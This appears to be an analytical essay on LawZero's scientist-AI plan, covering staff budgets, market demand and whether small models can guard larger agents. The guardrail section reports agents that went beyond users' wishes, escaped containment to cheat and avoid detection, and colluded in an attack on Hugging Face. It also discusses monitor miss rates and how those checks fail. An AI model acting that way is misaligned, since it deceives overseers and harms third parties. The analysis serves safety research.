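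For the same reason, a narrow model can't act as its own guardrail. Evo 2, for example, has no way to represent a specified harm or its probability, so its developers had to decide which viruses to leave out of the training data. Epoch AI found documented safeguards in only 1.4% of biology models other than frontier language models. Even where developers have left out dangerous data, anyone with the weights may be able to restore the missing ability by fine-tuning.

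So a model without goals can still be dangerous if someone with harmful goals uses it. The White House's 2023 order on AI, since revoked, addressed this risk by requiring developers to report models trained mainly on biological sequences using more than 10<sup>23</sup> operations, according to Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives*. Training Evo 2 took more than 20 times that many operations, though it cost less than training V3.

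A more promising plan would be to combine the two kinds of model. Because program outputs count as facts in Bengio's design, a Predictor's data could include the statement "AlphaFold 3 returned this structure for this sequence". The Predictor could then estimate whether the real protein has that shape, given how often AlphaFold is wrong about similar proteins. Evo 2 is already available, and Biohub's *AI models* offers the open-source program ESMFold2, which predicts and designs structures, and an atlas of 6.8 billion proteins.

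The Predictor itself could start from an open-weight model, as ether0 did. Fine-tuning a 24-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens of chemistry or biology would take 1.4 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations and cost about $23,000, but the Predictor would lose its safety guarantee. The Predictor's most direct competitor would be an agent like Claude with the same free tools, which already works in the laboratory. To be worth choosing, the Predictor would need to predict more reliably which designs will fail. A laboratory could test this cheaply by having both systems assign a probability of success to each of several hundred designs before making any of them.

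## How much of the budget must go to researchers' pay?

Paying the team LawZero wants to build would probably take between a third and two-thirds of a C$300 million budget over five years, if salaries average C$100,000 to C$200,000. LawZero couldn't match what the leading AI companies pay. At Anthropic's average, a team of 200 would use up the whole budget in ten months.

### What the leading companies pay

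The largest sums in the news are offers, which outsiders can rarely confirm. In June 2025, Altman said that Meta had offered OpenAI employees signing bonuses of $100 million. Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, replied that only a few senior people had received offers of that size. *Anthropic’s employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter* (Kabir, 2026) reports that one researcher, whom Meta recruited with a package reportedly worth more than $1 billion, left in September 2026 after a year. Such packages usually pay out over several years, so someone who leaves early probably collects only part of the money.

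Company accounts are a better guide to ordinary pay. Anthropic spent $1.7 billion on its employees in the third quarter of 2026, and Kabir puts the average at $106,920 a month, or about $1.28 million a year. This implies a workforce of about 5,300. The average includes office staff, so researchers probably earn more than that.

Much of this pay seems to be in shares. Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million in the quarter, but an adjusted operating profit of $2.463 billion, according to Caijing's *Anthropic第三季度营收170亿美元* (2026). The adjusted figure leaves out share-based pay and charitable charges, of which $1.96 billion was for matching employees' donations. The rest of the difference should be roughly the share-based pay:

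2.463 + 0.567 − 1.96 ≈ $1.07 billion

If the $1.7 billion includes these shares, they make up about 63% of it, and Anthropic spends an average of about $475,000 a year per employee on cash pay and benefits.

OpenAI's British subsidiary has a similar split between salaries and shares. *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025* (Ingham, 2026) reports that the subsidiary spent £258 million on an average of 110 employees that year, or about £2.3 million each. Of this, £87 million was salaries and £168 million was shares, or about £790,000 and £1.5 million per person, according to BriefTea's *OpenAI's 110 London staff got about £2.3m each last year*. The average cost per employee roughly doubled from £1.1 million the year before.

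LawZero is a nonprofit and has no shares to give. In February 2026, Anthropic let current and former employees sell $5–6 billion worth of their shares at a company valuation of about $350 billion, according to Sacra's *Anthropic*. The company has since filed to list on the stock market at a valuation that could reach $1.5 trillion, which would make shares kept in February worth about four times as much.

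### What LawZero and public bodies offer

A job board's copy of LawZero's *AI Safety Research Scientist (ML focus)* posting gives a salary range of C$80,000 to C$120,000. Job boards often estimate salaries themselves, so this may not be LawZero's own figure. LawZero's *Legal Counsel* posting gives no salary, but its listed benefits include health insurance, an employer contribution of 4% of salary to retirement savings, and another 8% for further savings or bonuses.

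At C$1.40 to the US dollar, the rate used in all these estimates, the top of the job board's range is about $86,000. Anthropic's average pay is 15 times that, and the cash portion alone is more than five times as much.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, advertised research posts in 2025 at about £65,000 to £145,000 a year. OpenAI's average London salary is more than five times the top of that range, excluding shares. Yet the institute has recruited people who can test how well frontier models carry out cyberattacks. The Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit, has people who can train language models from scratch. Low pay doesn't prevent an organization from hiring competent researchers, though it may make it harder to hire people who have trained frontier models.

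### The staff share as computing bills grow

In 2024, Ben Cottier and others at Epoch AI estimated the full cost of developing four models from 2020 to 2023: GPT-3, GPT-4, Meta's OPT-175B and Google's Gemini Ultra. They counted experiments as well as the final training run. Pay for research staff, including company shares, made up 29–49% of the total, and hardware and energy made up the rest.

Computing is now a much larger expense. Anthropic spent $9.863 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Sacra. Counting only pay and computing, as Cottier did, gives a staff share of:

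1.7 / (1.7 + 9.863) ≈ 15%

The comparison is inexact because Anthropic's figures cover the whole company, including sales staff and the chips used to answer customers' questions, while Cottier counted only the cost of developing particular models. If research used half of Anthropic's staff and half of its computing, the staff share would still be 15%, but it would be higher if research used a larger fraction of the staff than of the computing.

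Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, puts Anthropic's total operating expenses at $17.5 billion. Pay was about 10% of that total, or 11% if the unusual charge for matching donations is excluded.

OpenAI seems to spend a larger part of its money on people. The Wall Street Journal reported in December 2025 that OpenAI's share awards averaged about $1.5 million for each of roughly 4,000 employees, or about $6 billion in all. *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* (Zitron, 2026) reports the company's total spending. The share awards equal about 18% of that $34 billion, before counting salaries.

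The staff share has probably fallen because computing bills can grow faster than a company can hire. Anthropic's computing costs were 4.3 times as high in the first nine months of 2026 as in the same months of 2025. To keep the staff share constant, Anthropic would have had to hire several times as many people or pay them several times as much.

Even a small developer needs some minimum number of people, however little computing it uses. The last training stage of FutureHouse's chemistry model cost about $74,000, which is less than a year's pay for one experienced American researcher. A low staff share at frontier developers is therefore no reason to expect a low share at LawZero.

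### A team of 200 on C$300 million

*Ottawa will back LawZero as Bengio's research lab seeks money to expand* (Hemmadi, 2026) reports that LawZero began raising money in February 2026 to grow to more than 200 staff. By July it had about 40 staff. Its executive director, Sam Ramadori, told The Logic that he could see it reaching 100 within a year and well over 300 later.

Suppose LawZero grows steadily from 40 people to 100 in the first year and to 200 in the second, and then stays at that size. It would pay for an average of 70 people in the first year, 150 in the second and 200 each year after that. That adds up to 420 years of salary over three years and 820 over five. The table includes an assumed 25% on top of each salary for retirement savings, insurance and payroll taxes.

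| Average salary | Cost per person per year | Three years | Share of C$300 million | Five years | Share of C$300 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C$100,000 | C$125,000 | C$53 million | 18% | C$103 million | 34% |
| C$200,000 | C$250,000 | C$105 million | 35% | C$205 million | 68% |
| C$400,000 | C$500,000 | C$210 million | 70% | C$410 million | 137% |

The first row uses the middle of the job board's range. The second is a guess at what LawZero might need to pay to keep good researchers from leaving for ordinary technology companies. The third is still well below the cash part of Anthropic's average. The 200 staff would include lawyers, managers and engineers as well as researchers, which should lower the average somewhat. LawZero is also hiring a director to build an evaluations team independent of its main research, so some of its technical staff will check others' work.

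LawZero told The Globe and Mail in February 2026 that most of its spending is for compute. On a budget of C$300 million, that means pay must stay below C$150 million. The average salary could then be at most about C$146,000 if the budget is spent over five years, or C$286,000 if it is spent over three. So the statement fits the hiring plan if LawZero either pays modestly or spends the money quickly. If the team kept growing to 300 people in the third year, the limit would fall to about C$112,000 over five years, or C$255,000 over three.

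At LawZero's present size, pay and computing may cost about the same. Forty people at the two lower pay levels would cost C$5–10 million (US$3.6–7.1 million) a year. The final run to train one small model from scratch costs about US$1.2 million. If that run took 10–23% of research computing, as at OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai, the computing total would be about US$5–12 million. Nvidia donates some of the computing, so pay may be a larger share of LawZero's actual spending than in this estimate.

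Fine-tuning would further increase the share of the budget that goes to researchers' pay, since a $47,000 run costs about as much as one researcher at the middle pay level for three months.

### Who would take the pay cut?

A researcher who moved from Anthropic to LawZero would typically take a pay cut of at least 80%, even if LawZero paid them C$200,000. But people don't choose jobs only for money, and the Meta researcher's departure suggests that even a very large pay package doesn't always keep someone.

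In October 2026, after safety-minded employees had resigned from both Anthropic and OpenAI, Yoshua Bengio published an appeal for others to follow. According to the summary on his website, it asks employees of frontier companies whether their work is truly leading toward a safer future. If even a few dozen people joined LawZero in response, they would make up a large part of its technical staff. But those who leave could also go to universities, government institutes or other safety nonprofits, or start their own organizations.

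The donations that Anthropic matched are better evidence that many of its employees care about more than their own pay. The matching charge was $1.96 billion for one quarter, which was more than the whole quarter's pay and 56 times what LawZero had raised by the time of Bengio's 80,000 Hours interview. But generous employees also have a reason to stay. Someone who earns $1.28 million and gives away $500,000 could fund almost three researchers at LawZero's middle pay level. They would do more good by moving to LawZero only if they were worth more to it than the researchers their donations could fund.

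The stock market listing could hinder or help recruitment. Employees who expect the price to rise, or who would lose shares they haven't fully earned, have a reason to stay. Once they can sell freely, many will have enough money to take a C$200,000 salary without hardship. LawZero might therefore find it easier to recruit experienced people from Anthropic a year or two after a listing than before it.

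Being in Montreal helps LawZero with some hires. It grew out of Mila, the AI research institute that Bengio founded, and works in the same building, so it can recruit researchers who already live nearby and know the work. Pay for most jobs is also lower in Montreal than in San Francisco, but the saving is probably smaller for the people the leading companies want most. London is cheaper than San Francisco too, but OpenAI pays its staff there an average of more than £2 million a year. LawZero also advertised the research post as on-site, which rules out anyone living elsewhere who doesn't want to move.

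### When an expensive hire pays for itself

The strongest reason to pay researchers more is that some efficiency methods are known only inside the leading companies. Researchers who have worked on those companies' training runs may know which published ideas fail at scale and which problems to expect.

Suppose a new hire's experience halves the compute needed for a run. On a $16 million run, roughly the cost of pretraining a model the size of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, this saves $8 million, or six years of Anthropic's average pay. On the small $1.2 million run, it saves $600,000, which is less than six months of the same pay. The saving is larger if the experience also makes earlier experiments cheaper or prevents a failed run. Matching the companies' pay therefore makes more sense once LawZero trains large models than it does now.

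The same argument applies to the whole budget. A developer whose methods are half a year out of date needs about 2.4 times as much compute, so its C$150 million of computing would achieve about as much as C$61 million spent with current methods. The C$89 million difference would pay ten people at Anthropic's average for almost five years. Hiring ten such people would raise the yearly cost of a 200-person team from C$50 million to about C$65 million, if the other 190 stayed at the middle level.

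Ten hires would be unlikely to recover the whole loss. Confidentiality agreements generally prevent people from taking a former employer's secrets with them, though not from using their general skill. Their knowledge also goes out of date quickly, because their former colleagues keep finding better methods. Some of it concerns reinforcement learning, which scientist AI can use only in restricted forms. DeepSeek and Moonshot AI still publish many of their methods, so LawZero can get part of the same knowledge free. A few experienced people to lead the training runs seem worth high salaries, but the case for paying the whole team that way is much weaker. Large differences in pay could also cause resentment in an organization that asks most of its staff to accept less for its mission.

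### Replacing staff with AI systems

LawZero could also need fewer people if AI systems did part of the research. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI do the work of improving AI, and the company told investors that it would lose to its rivals if this plan failed.

For some kinds of work, AI is already far cheaper than people. Sacra reports that about 950 Claude agents used 210 million tokens in a 21-hour search of biological data, and helped to identify an enzyme system whose function is still under investigation. Anthropic charges $50 per million output tokens and $10 per million input tokens for Fable 5.1. At those prices, the search would cost at most $10,500, which is less than one month's pay for a researcher at LawZero's middle pay level. This comparison leaves out the pay of the people who set up the search and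 checked its results.

If AI tools let 150 people do the work of 200, LawZero would save C$12.5 million a year at the middle pay level, minus the cost of the tools. The saving is likely to be largest in engineering, such as writing training code or making a training run use its chips more efficiently, because a program can quickly test the result. LawZero's central research question, whether a Predictor's probabilities for uncheckable claims are honest, is harder to hand over to AI. No program can score the answer, so an AI assistant could produce work that is convincing but wrong.

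Yoshua Bengio's website describes recent incidents in which AI agents escaped their containment to cheat on assigned tasks and tried to avoid detection. An agent that cheated in the same way while testing a Predictor could make an unsafe system look safe. LawZero would therefore need people to check such work who understand it well enough to notice the cheating.

AI assistance also does little to close the gap with the leading companies, which can run more copies of better models. In one week of July 2026, research by AI systems used about 12% of Anthropic's research compute. The same share of a C$150 million computing budget would be C$18 million, or C$3.6 million a year over five years. LawZero would pay 14 researchers at the middle level about the same amount. If the AI systems replaced more than 14 people, LawZero would save money overall, and a larger share of its spending would go to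 computing.

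## Can a smaller model serve as a guardrail for larger agents?

A smaller model can probably be a useful guardrail for a larger agent, at least against the agent's mistakes and overreach. Anthropic already uses smaller models this way, and they catch most dangerous actions with little extra computing. There is much less evidence that a small guardrail would work against a more capable agent trying to get past it, the case that worries Bengio most.

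Bengio argues that a guardrail can be cheap because it specializes in predicting harm. He also told 80,000 Hours that any imperfect guardrail is hopeless against an agent trained specifically to beat it. Both claims can be true if specialization is enough for judging ordinary actions and the agent's greater ability matters mainly when it is looking for the guardrail's mistakes.

### What the job requires

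Bengio wants a guardrail to estimate both the risk of harm and the uncertainty of that estimate, so that the surrounding code can refuse an action when the uncertainty is too high. A small model would be uncertain more often, so some of its weakness would lead to refused actions instead of missed harms, provided it reports high uncertainty on questions that are too hard for it.

Refusing an action is safe only if what happens instead is safe. A chatbot that withholds an answer usually does no damage, but an agent that stops halfway through moving a database might. Bengio and colleagues therefore say an agent needs a conservative default action. Lu and Bengio add intermediate options, such as asking the agent for a revised plan or running further checks.

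The code also has to track the total risk. If each of 100 actions raises the log-odds of harm by 0.05, each one stays below a threshold of 0.1 and is allowed. But if the effects add up, they total 5, which turns a 0.1% risk into about 13%. Bengio and colleagues suggest a risk budget for the whole series of actions and leave the details to future work.

The safety theorem doesn't cover honest mistakes caused by too little data or compute, so it doesn't establish how large the guardrail must be. A small Predictor could meet every condition of the theorem and still approve a dangerous action because it didn't understand the action.

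### Setting the threshold

Suppose a guardrail gives each action a risk score and blocks every action that scores above a threshold. The scores of harmless actions form a bell curve, and the scores of dangerous ones form another with the same spread. The centers of the two curves are four standard deviations apart for an accurate guardrail and three apart for a weaker one, whose curves therefore overlap more. The table shows the results for 10,000 harmless actions and 100 dangerous ones.

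| Threshold (standard deviations above the average harmless action) | Harmless actions blocked, either guardrail | Dangerous actions missed, accurate guardrail | Dangerous actions missed, weaker guardrail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 668 | 1 | 7 |
| 2 | 228 | 2 | 16 |
| 3 | 13 | 16 | 50 |

Raising the accurate guardrail's threshold from 2 to 3 blocks more than 200 fewer harmless actions but lets through 14 more dangerous ones. The weaker guardrail has a worse tradeoff. At a threshold of 1.5, it blocks 668 harmless actions and misses seven dangerous ones, both about three times as many as the accurate guardrail at 2. To miss only two dangerous actions, it would need a threshold of 1, which would block almost 1,600 harmless ones.

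Good calibration is not enough for a guardrail. If one action in a hundred is dangerous, a model that estimates a 1% risk for every action is perfectly calibrated but useless for deciding which ones to block.

### How well working guardrails do

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives error rates for a deployed guardrail. Claude Code is a coding agent, and in auto mode a classifier approves or blocks its riskier actions in place of the user. At launch the classifier was Sonnet 4.6, a tier below Anthropic's larger Opus models. It first makes a quick yes-or-no judgment, erring toward blocking, then reasons at length about the actions it flagged.

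| Stage | Harmless actions blocked | Dangerous actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Quick judgment only | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Quick judgment, then reasoning | 0.4% | 17% |

The 52 dangerous actions came from real sessions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few examples, the true miss rate for the full system could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

The bell curves for harmless and dangerous actions are about 2.9 standard deviations apart with the quick judgment and about 3.6 with the full system. If Anthropic had used the quick judgment alone and raised its threshold until it blocked only 0.4% of harmless actions, it would have missed about 41% of the dangerous ones. So a model of fixed size can become considerably more accurate by reasoning longer about suspicious cases.

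In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. A larger model might judge consent better, but better prediction of consequences alone would not fix these errors.

The guardrail still catches far more dangerous commands than the people it replaces. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study in which 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command among routine requests for approval. The testers caught 13.6% of these commands, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, also tested the classifier with synthetic attacks. The classifier's miss rate on such attacks fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened it.

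Wrongly blocking an action also doesn't usually stop the task, because Claude finds another way to do it. The software goes back to asking the user only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) describes a similar system that OpenAI has adopted for its coding agent, in which a separate agent reviews risky actions.

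Anthropic tuned its classifier to catch overeager behavior and honest mistakes, and wrote at launch that it didn't see agents pursuing their own goals in practice. The classifier's results are therefore good evidence that a smaller model can catch a larger one's blunders, but weak evidence that it can catch deliberate deception.

### The cost of running a guardrail

Other classifiers show how quickly the added compute can fall. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) built filters to stop Claude from helping people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. The filters added 23.7% to the compute needed to run the model and increased refusals of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points. A year later, Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reported about 1% added compute and a refusal rate of 0.05% on harmless queries. Testers found one serious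 vulnerability in more than 1,700 hours of attempts to break the new system.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, explain that part of the saving came from using two classifiers in sequence. A small one screened everything and passed about 10% of the traffic to another three times its size. If the large classifier costs one unit per exchange, the average cost is:

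1/3 + 10% × 1 ≈ 0.43 units

The small classifier accounted for about 77% of this cost, so Anthropic replaced it with a probe, a simple formula applied to signals that the guarded model already produces while writing its answer. The probe made the system about eight times cheaper, so without it the added cost would have been roughly 8% instead of 1%.

LawZero could copy the two-step design but probably not the probe, because only a closed model's developer can see its internal signals. A guardrail against all kinds of harm would also need to do more than a filter for a few kinds of weapons. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* reports that safety reasoning took up to 16% of total compute in some of the company's 2025 launches. 10–20% seems a better guess than 1% for a broad guardrail from an outside developer.

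### Does a guardrail need to be large?

Specialization seems to matter more than size for recognizing harmful text. OpenAI fine-tuned its two open-weight gpt-oss models to classify text according to a written policy, and its *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* compares the fine-tuned versions with the originals. The scores below are F1 scores, which combine the share of harmful texts a model catches with the share of its flags that are correct.

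| Model | OpenAI's moderation benchmark | ToxicChat benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 78.7% | 75.9% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 80.4% | 76.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b, fine-tuned | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| gpt-oss-120b, fine-tuned | 82.9% | 79.3% |
| GPT-5-thinking | 79.8% | 81.0% |

Moving from the small model to the large one added at most 1.7 points, while fine-tuning the small one added about four. But the size gap between the models is smaller than you would expect from their names, since they use only 3.6 billion and 5.1 billion parameters per token.

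A guardrail's size matters more in harder cases. Sharma and colleagues found that larger classifiers generally blocked fewer harmless requests at the same level of protection. They also found false alarms on 1.5% of easier chemistry questions but 26% of hard ones. A guardrail with that error pattern would interfere most with agents doing advanced scientific work.

A guardrail also has to forecast what an action will cause, and larger general models are usually better forecasters. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026), GPT-5 beat GPT-5 Mini, and Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash.

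In *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026) tested 24 models on simulated worlds. They ran each simulation up to a certain point, asked the models what would happen next, and usually replayed the rest 1,000 times to find the true probabilities. Overall scores had a correlation of 0.86 with general capability.

In one of their tasks, the models predicted how many people would catch a disease if part of the population was vaccinated, much as a guardrail predicts what will happen if an agent takes an action. More capable models did better on this task too (correlation 0.67). But when the models forecast the same epidemics without vaccination, only seven of the 24 beat a standard set of epidemic equations, which cost almost nothing to run. A small guardrail could use specialized programs like these equations where they exist.

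Serious harms are rare, and all 24 models overestimated rare events. In a city simulator, they gave average probabilities of 5–30% to events that happened 1.5% of the time, and the less capable models tended to overestimate more. A guardrail with this bias would block too many actions. Comparing the risk with and without the action should cancel some of the bias, if the model overestimates both.

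The correlation with capability was only 0.18 on one set of questions about a strategy game, and no model beat a forecast based on how often similar events happened in other games. Lee and colleagues tested general models with little time to reason, whereas Turtel, Franklin and colleagues fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter forecaster that did as well as the much more expensive o1. Training can therefore make up for some of the difference in size, but it is still unknown whether it can do so for forecasting the effects of an agent's actions.

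### A small add-on or a second frontier model

A guardrail as large as the agent would roughly double the cost of training, while a small one would add very little. The table compares possible guardrails for an agent trained with 10<sup>26</sup> operations, priced at DeepSeek-V3's cost per operation.

| Guardrail | Final training run | Added to the agent's training cost |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | $1.2 million | 0.7% |
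| 49 billion active parameters | $16 million | 10% |
| As large as the agent | $160 million | 100% |

These figures exclude contextualization and the Explainer, and fine-tuning an open-weight model would cost far less.

The computation a guardrail adds depends on its size relative to the agent's. For an agent with 49 billion active parameters, an 8-billion-parameter guardrail that reads the same text once adds 16%. Averaging over eight sets of explanations would take about 3.6 times as much computation and add 59%. Averaging only for the most suspicious tenth of actions would bring the total added to about 22%. Anthropic saves more computation by letting Claude read files and edit a project's own code without any check.

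A larger monitor may still be worth its cost. As Wiblin understood it, Anthropic had tried using other models to monitor its Mythos model, but chose Mythos itself because it was smarter. But he pointed out that if the company doesn't trust Mythos as an agent, it has little reason to trust it as a monitor.

### The value of an independent monitor

Wiblin argued, and Bengio fully agreed, that even a much less intelligent scientist AI would be useful as an independent judge, because it would be less likely to scheme on the agent's behalf. Lu and Bengio describe an incident that gives some reason for this concern. In a 2026 cybersecurity test at OpenAI, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and roughly 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The incident shows that AI agents can cooperate in breaking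 rules, although none of these agents was acting as a monitor.

Independence can also make up for lower accuracy. Suppose a company's own monitor misses 17% of dangerous actions and an outside guardrail misses 40%. If their mistakes are unrelated, both miss the same action only 6.8% of the time:

17% × 40% = 6.8%

If the outside guardrail misses everything the first monitor misses, the combined miss rate stays at 17%. A second copy of the company's monitor would be much more accurate than the outside guardrail, but it might catch almost nothing that the first copy misses. Adding a second monitor also causes more false alarms. If each wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless actions, together they could block up to 0.8%.

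Anthropic's weapons filters provide some evidence for this effect. Cunningham and colleagues found that a probe and a separate classifier worked better together than either alone, because each caught things the other missed.

But a small Predictor might not be very independent of the agent. It would learn from much the same internet text, and an ordinary language model would probably label that text. Some actions are also hard for every monitor to judge, and independence helps less with a monitor's lack of knowledge than with its dishonesty. If recognizing an attack takes expert knowledge of software vulnerabilities, even an honest guardrail without that knowledge will miss it.

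This makes a small guardrail more promising as an addition to a company's monitors than as a replacement for them. Bengio also describes its first use as an addition, which companies would adopt to reduce risk while researchers develop a safer agent. A company could measure the benefit cheaply by having a small Predictor judge recorded actions that its own monitor had wrongly approved. If the Predictor flagged half of them without raising many false alarms, it would be worth adding even if it was the weaker monitor overall.

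## How capable must scientist AI be to replace agents?

To replace agents in an open market, scientist AI would have to complete valuable tasks almost as often as the best commercial agents. If a frontier agent finishes a $100 task 83% of the time, a safer system at the same price might need to finish it 82% of the time to win the customer. If the law made customers pay for all the harm their AI does, the required success rate might fall to 74%. A less capable system could win where tasks are cheap, results are easy to check or accidents are very expensive.

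### Why customers want agents

*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (Gwern Branwen, 2016) compares agents with "tool AIs", which only answer questions and leave people to act on the answers. Gwern argues that people mostly want the result. For example, a driver who asks for directions would rather be at the destination without driving.

Leaving a person in charge of the last step also wastes much of the AI's speed. Suppose an AI drafts a contract in 50 minutes and a lawyer takes 10 minutes to approve it. If the AI becomes ten times faster, the job takes 15 minutes instead of 60. An agent that could send the contract without approval would take 5 minutes. The better the AI gets, the more the customer gains by removing the person. Chess players at first chose most of the moves themselves and used programs to catch blunders. By about 2007, according to Gwern, human-computer teams increasingly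 lost because of the human's mistakes.

Gwern also expects agents to become more intelligent than tools, because an agent can choose what to learn from. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo reached professional level by predicting the moves in human games, but became superhuman by playing against itself. Gwern adds a proof that an agent can never be worse than a tool, since it can always decline to act. But the proof holds only if the agent has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help, so it doesn't show which kind of system is better on a limited budget.

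Gwern concludes that customers will prefer agents unless they are "considerably worse", although regulation and the fear of rare disasters may slow the shift to agents. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online companion to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, likewise says that AI companies build agents because agents make business sense and users want them.

### Building an agent, or doing without one

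The agent that Bengio plans to build from the Predictor would do the work itself, so the argument against tools wouldn't apply to it. But it would have to match other agents' capabilities, which is why Bengio conceded in April 2026 that it would need about as much compute as they do.

Compute might not be enough. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Wiblin pointed out to Bengio that models from a year or two earlier knew a great deal but struggled to navigate a web page, and needed a lot of extra training to become useful agents. Bengio replied that the Predictor could learn from records of any agent's actions and their results, even if another company built the agent.

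AlphaGo's history suggests a limit to this method. A Predictor that learned only from other agents' records would know less about plans that none of those agents had tried. Bengio would address this by having the system choose experiments for their information gain, the amount by which a result should reduce its uncertainty. An experiment certain to distinguish two equally likely theories provides one bit of information, while an experiment for which both predict the same result provides none. A guardrail would reject harmful experiments. The developer would still have to retrain or fine-tune the system to build the results into its weights. Bengio expects the agentic version to take years rather than months.

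The researcher Eric Drexler questions whether most customers need general agents. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he describes a world in which many specialized AI services each do a bounded task. For example, one service might read a supplier's invoice, another might compare it with the order, and an ordinary program might then make the payment. Gwern summarizes Drexler's view as a prediction that narrow tools will win economically despite the advantages of agents. Drexler doesn't dismiss the dangers of agents, and in a passage quoted in *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents*, he writes that the importance of such concerns is "assumed, not debated".

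Some software, such as spreadsheets, supports Drexler's view, because few people want it to act on its own. But a spreadsheet is useful because a person is already doing the work. When a company wants to hand over that work, somebody has to divide it into bounded tasks and handle the cases that fit none of them, and an agent can do both.

### What customers pay for

Usage data from 2025 and 2026 show that cheap open-weight models now handle much of the usage, while customers still spend most of their money on the leading closed models. The best data come from services that connect customers to many competing models.

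On OpenRouter, one of these services, closed models received close to 80% of tokens and nearly 96% of revenue between May and September 2025, according to MIT Sloan's account of research by Nagle and Yue. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah et al., 2025) put open models' share at about a third of tokens by late 2025, and the investor Tunguz put it at 69% in a snapshot from June 2026. But OpenRouter handles only about 1% of the world's spending on running AI models, and it attracts people who like to switch between models, so open models probably have a smaller share elsewhere.

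Vercel, which hosts websites and software, runs a similar service for businesses. Its *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026) reports that open-weight models received less than 4% of spending in June. Its *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026) reports that they received 36% of tokens and 8.6% of spending in July. Their share of tokens reached 62% on August 22, according to Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026).

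The split depends heavily on the type of work:

| Type of work | Closed models | Open-weight models | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding agents, July 2026 | Anthropic had over 80% of spending | DeepSeek had nearly a third of tokens | Vercel |
| Back-office agents, June 2026 | Anthropic had at least 72% of spending | – | Vercel |
| Personal assistants, July 2026 | Google's share of tokens fell by more than half in a month | DeepSeek's share more than tripled | Vercel |
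| Role-play, late 2025 | About 42% of tokens | About 58% of tokens | Aubakirova and colleagues |

Back-office agents used 5% of the tokens in June but accounted for 14% of spending, so customers paid almost three times the average price per token for this work. Customers seem to pay most where they hand over whole tasks and mistakes have serious consequences. Scientist AI would have to take over these jobs, so this supports Gwern's view more than Drexler's.

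But customers don't always choose the most capable model. Anthropic's Fable 5 received 13.2% of Vercel's spending in July, less than Anthropic's cheaper Opus 4.8. Among businesses that use the spending platform Ramp, frontier models' share of usage fell from about 53% in early August 2026 to 45% by September, according to Fortune (2026). The average price these businesses paid per million tokens had fallen from $1.15 in March to 68 cents. The heaviest users of Vercel's service regularly run an average of 35 models, which fits Drexler's picture of many services, each doing what it does best.

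The most encouraging evidence for a follower comes from Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM 5.2, two open-weight models designed for long agent tasks. Vercel found that they accounted for more than 90% of the growth in open-weight models' share of spending in July, only weeks after their release. Customers will evidently pay for an agent somewhat behind the frontier, but GLM 5.2 cost about a fifth as much as Opus 4.8. Scientist AI would have to attract customers through safety rather than a low price, and these data don't show how much they would pay for it.

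Lower prices alone also seem to win few customers. Aubakirova and colleagues found that a 10% lower price was associated with only 0.5–0.7% more usage across models on OpenRouter. Their comparison covers models of very different quality, so it doesn't predict what would happen if one developer cut its price.

### A buyer's choice

A simple model can show how much success a customer would give up for safety. The expected net value of giving a task to an AI system is:

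net value = *pV* − *c* − *hL*

Here *p* is the chance that the system finishes the task, *V* is what the finished task is worth, *c* is the price of an attempt, *h* is the chance of a serious accident, and *L* is the part of the accident's cost that the customer pays. With *s* for the safer system and *f* for the frontier agent, the safer system wins if:

*p*<sub>s</sub> > *p*<sub>f</sub> − [(*c*<sub>f</sub> − *c*<sub>s</sub>) + (*h*<sub>f</sub> − *h*<sub>s</sub>)*L*] / *V*

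The terms in square brackets are what the customer saves on price and accidents by choosing the safer system. When the task is valuable, these savings offset only a small drop in the success rate.

Test results can supply realistic success rates. In mid-2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 83.4% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a demanding test of agents, and the best open model scored 67.9% (Carey, *Mozilla Report*). A scientist AI that matched the open model would trail GPT-5.5 by 15.5 points.

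To estimate the price, PitchBook (2026) uses a typical agent task that takes 60,000 input tokens and 12,000 output tokens per attempt. Each attempt costs $1.20 at Anthropic's prices for Fable 5.1, so $1 is a reasonable round figure.

Nobody has measured accident rates for scientist AI, so this example uses invented ones. Suppose the task is worth $100 and a serious accident, such as deleting or leaking other people's data, costs $100,000. If the frontier agent causes one such accident in 10,000 tasks and the safer system causes one in 100,000, the expected harm per task is $10 for the frontier agent and $1 for the safer system.

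Without a liability rule, other people may bear most of this harm. If the customer pays for only a tenth of it, the safer system saves the customer 90 cents per task, so that system needs a success rate of at least 83% − 0.9% = 82.1%.

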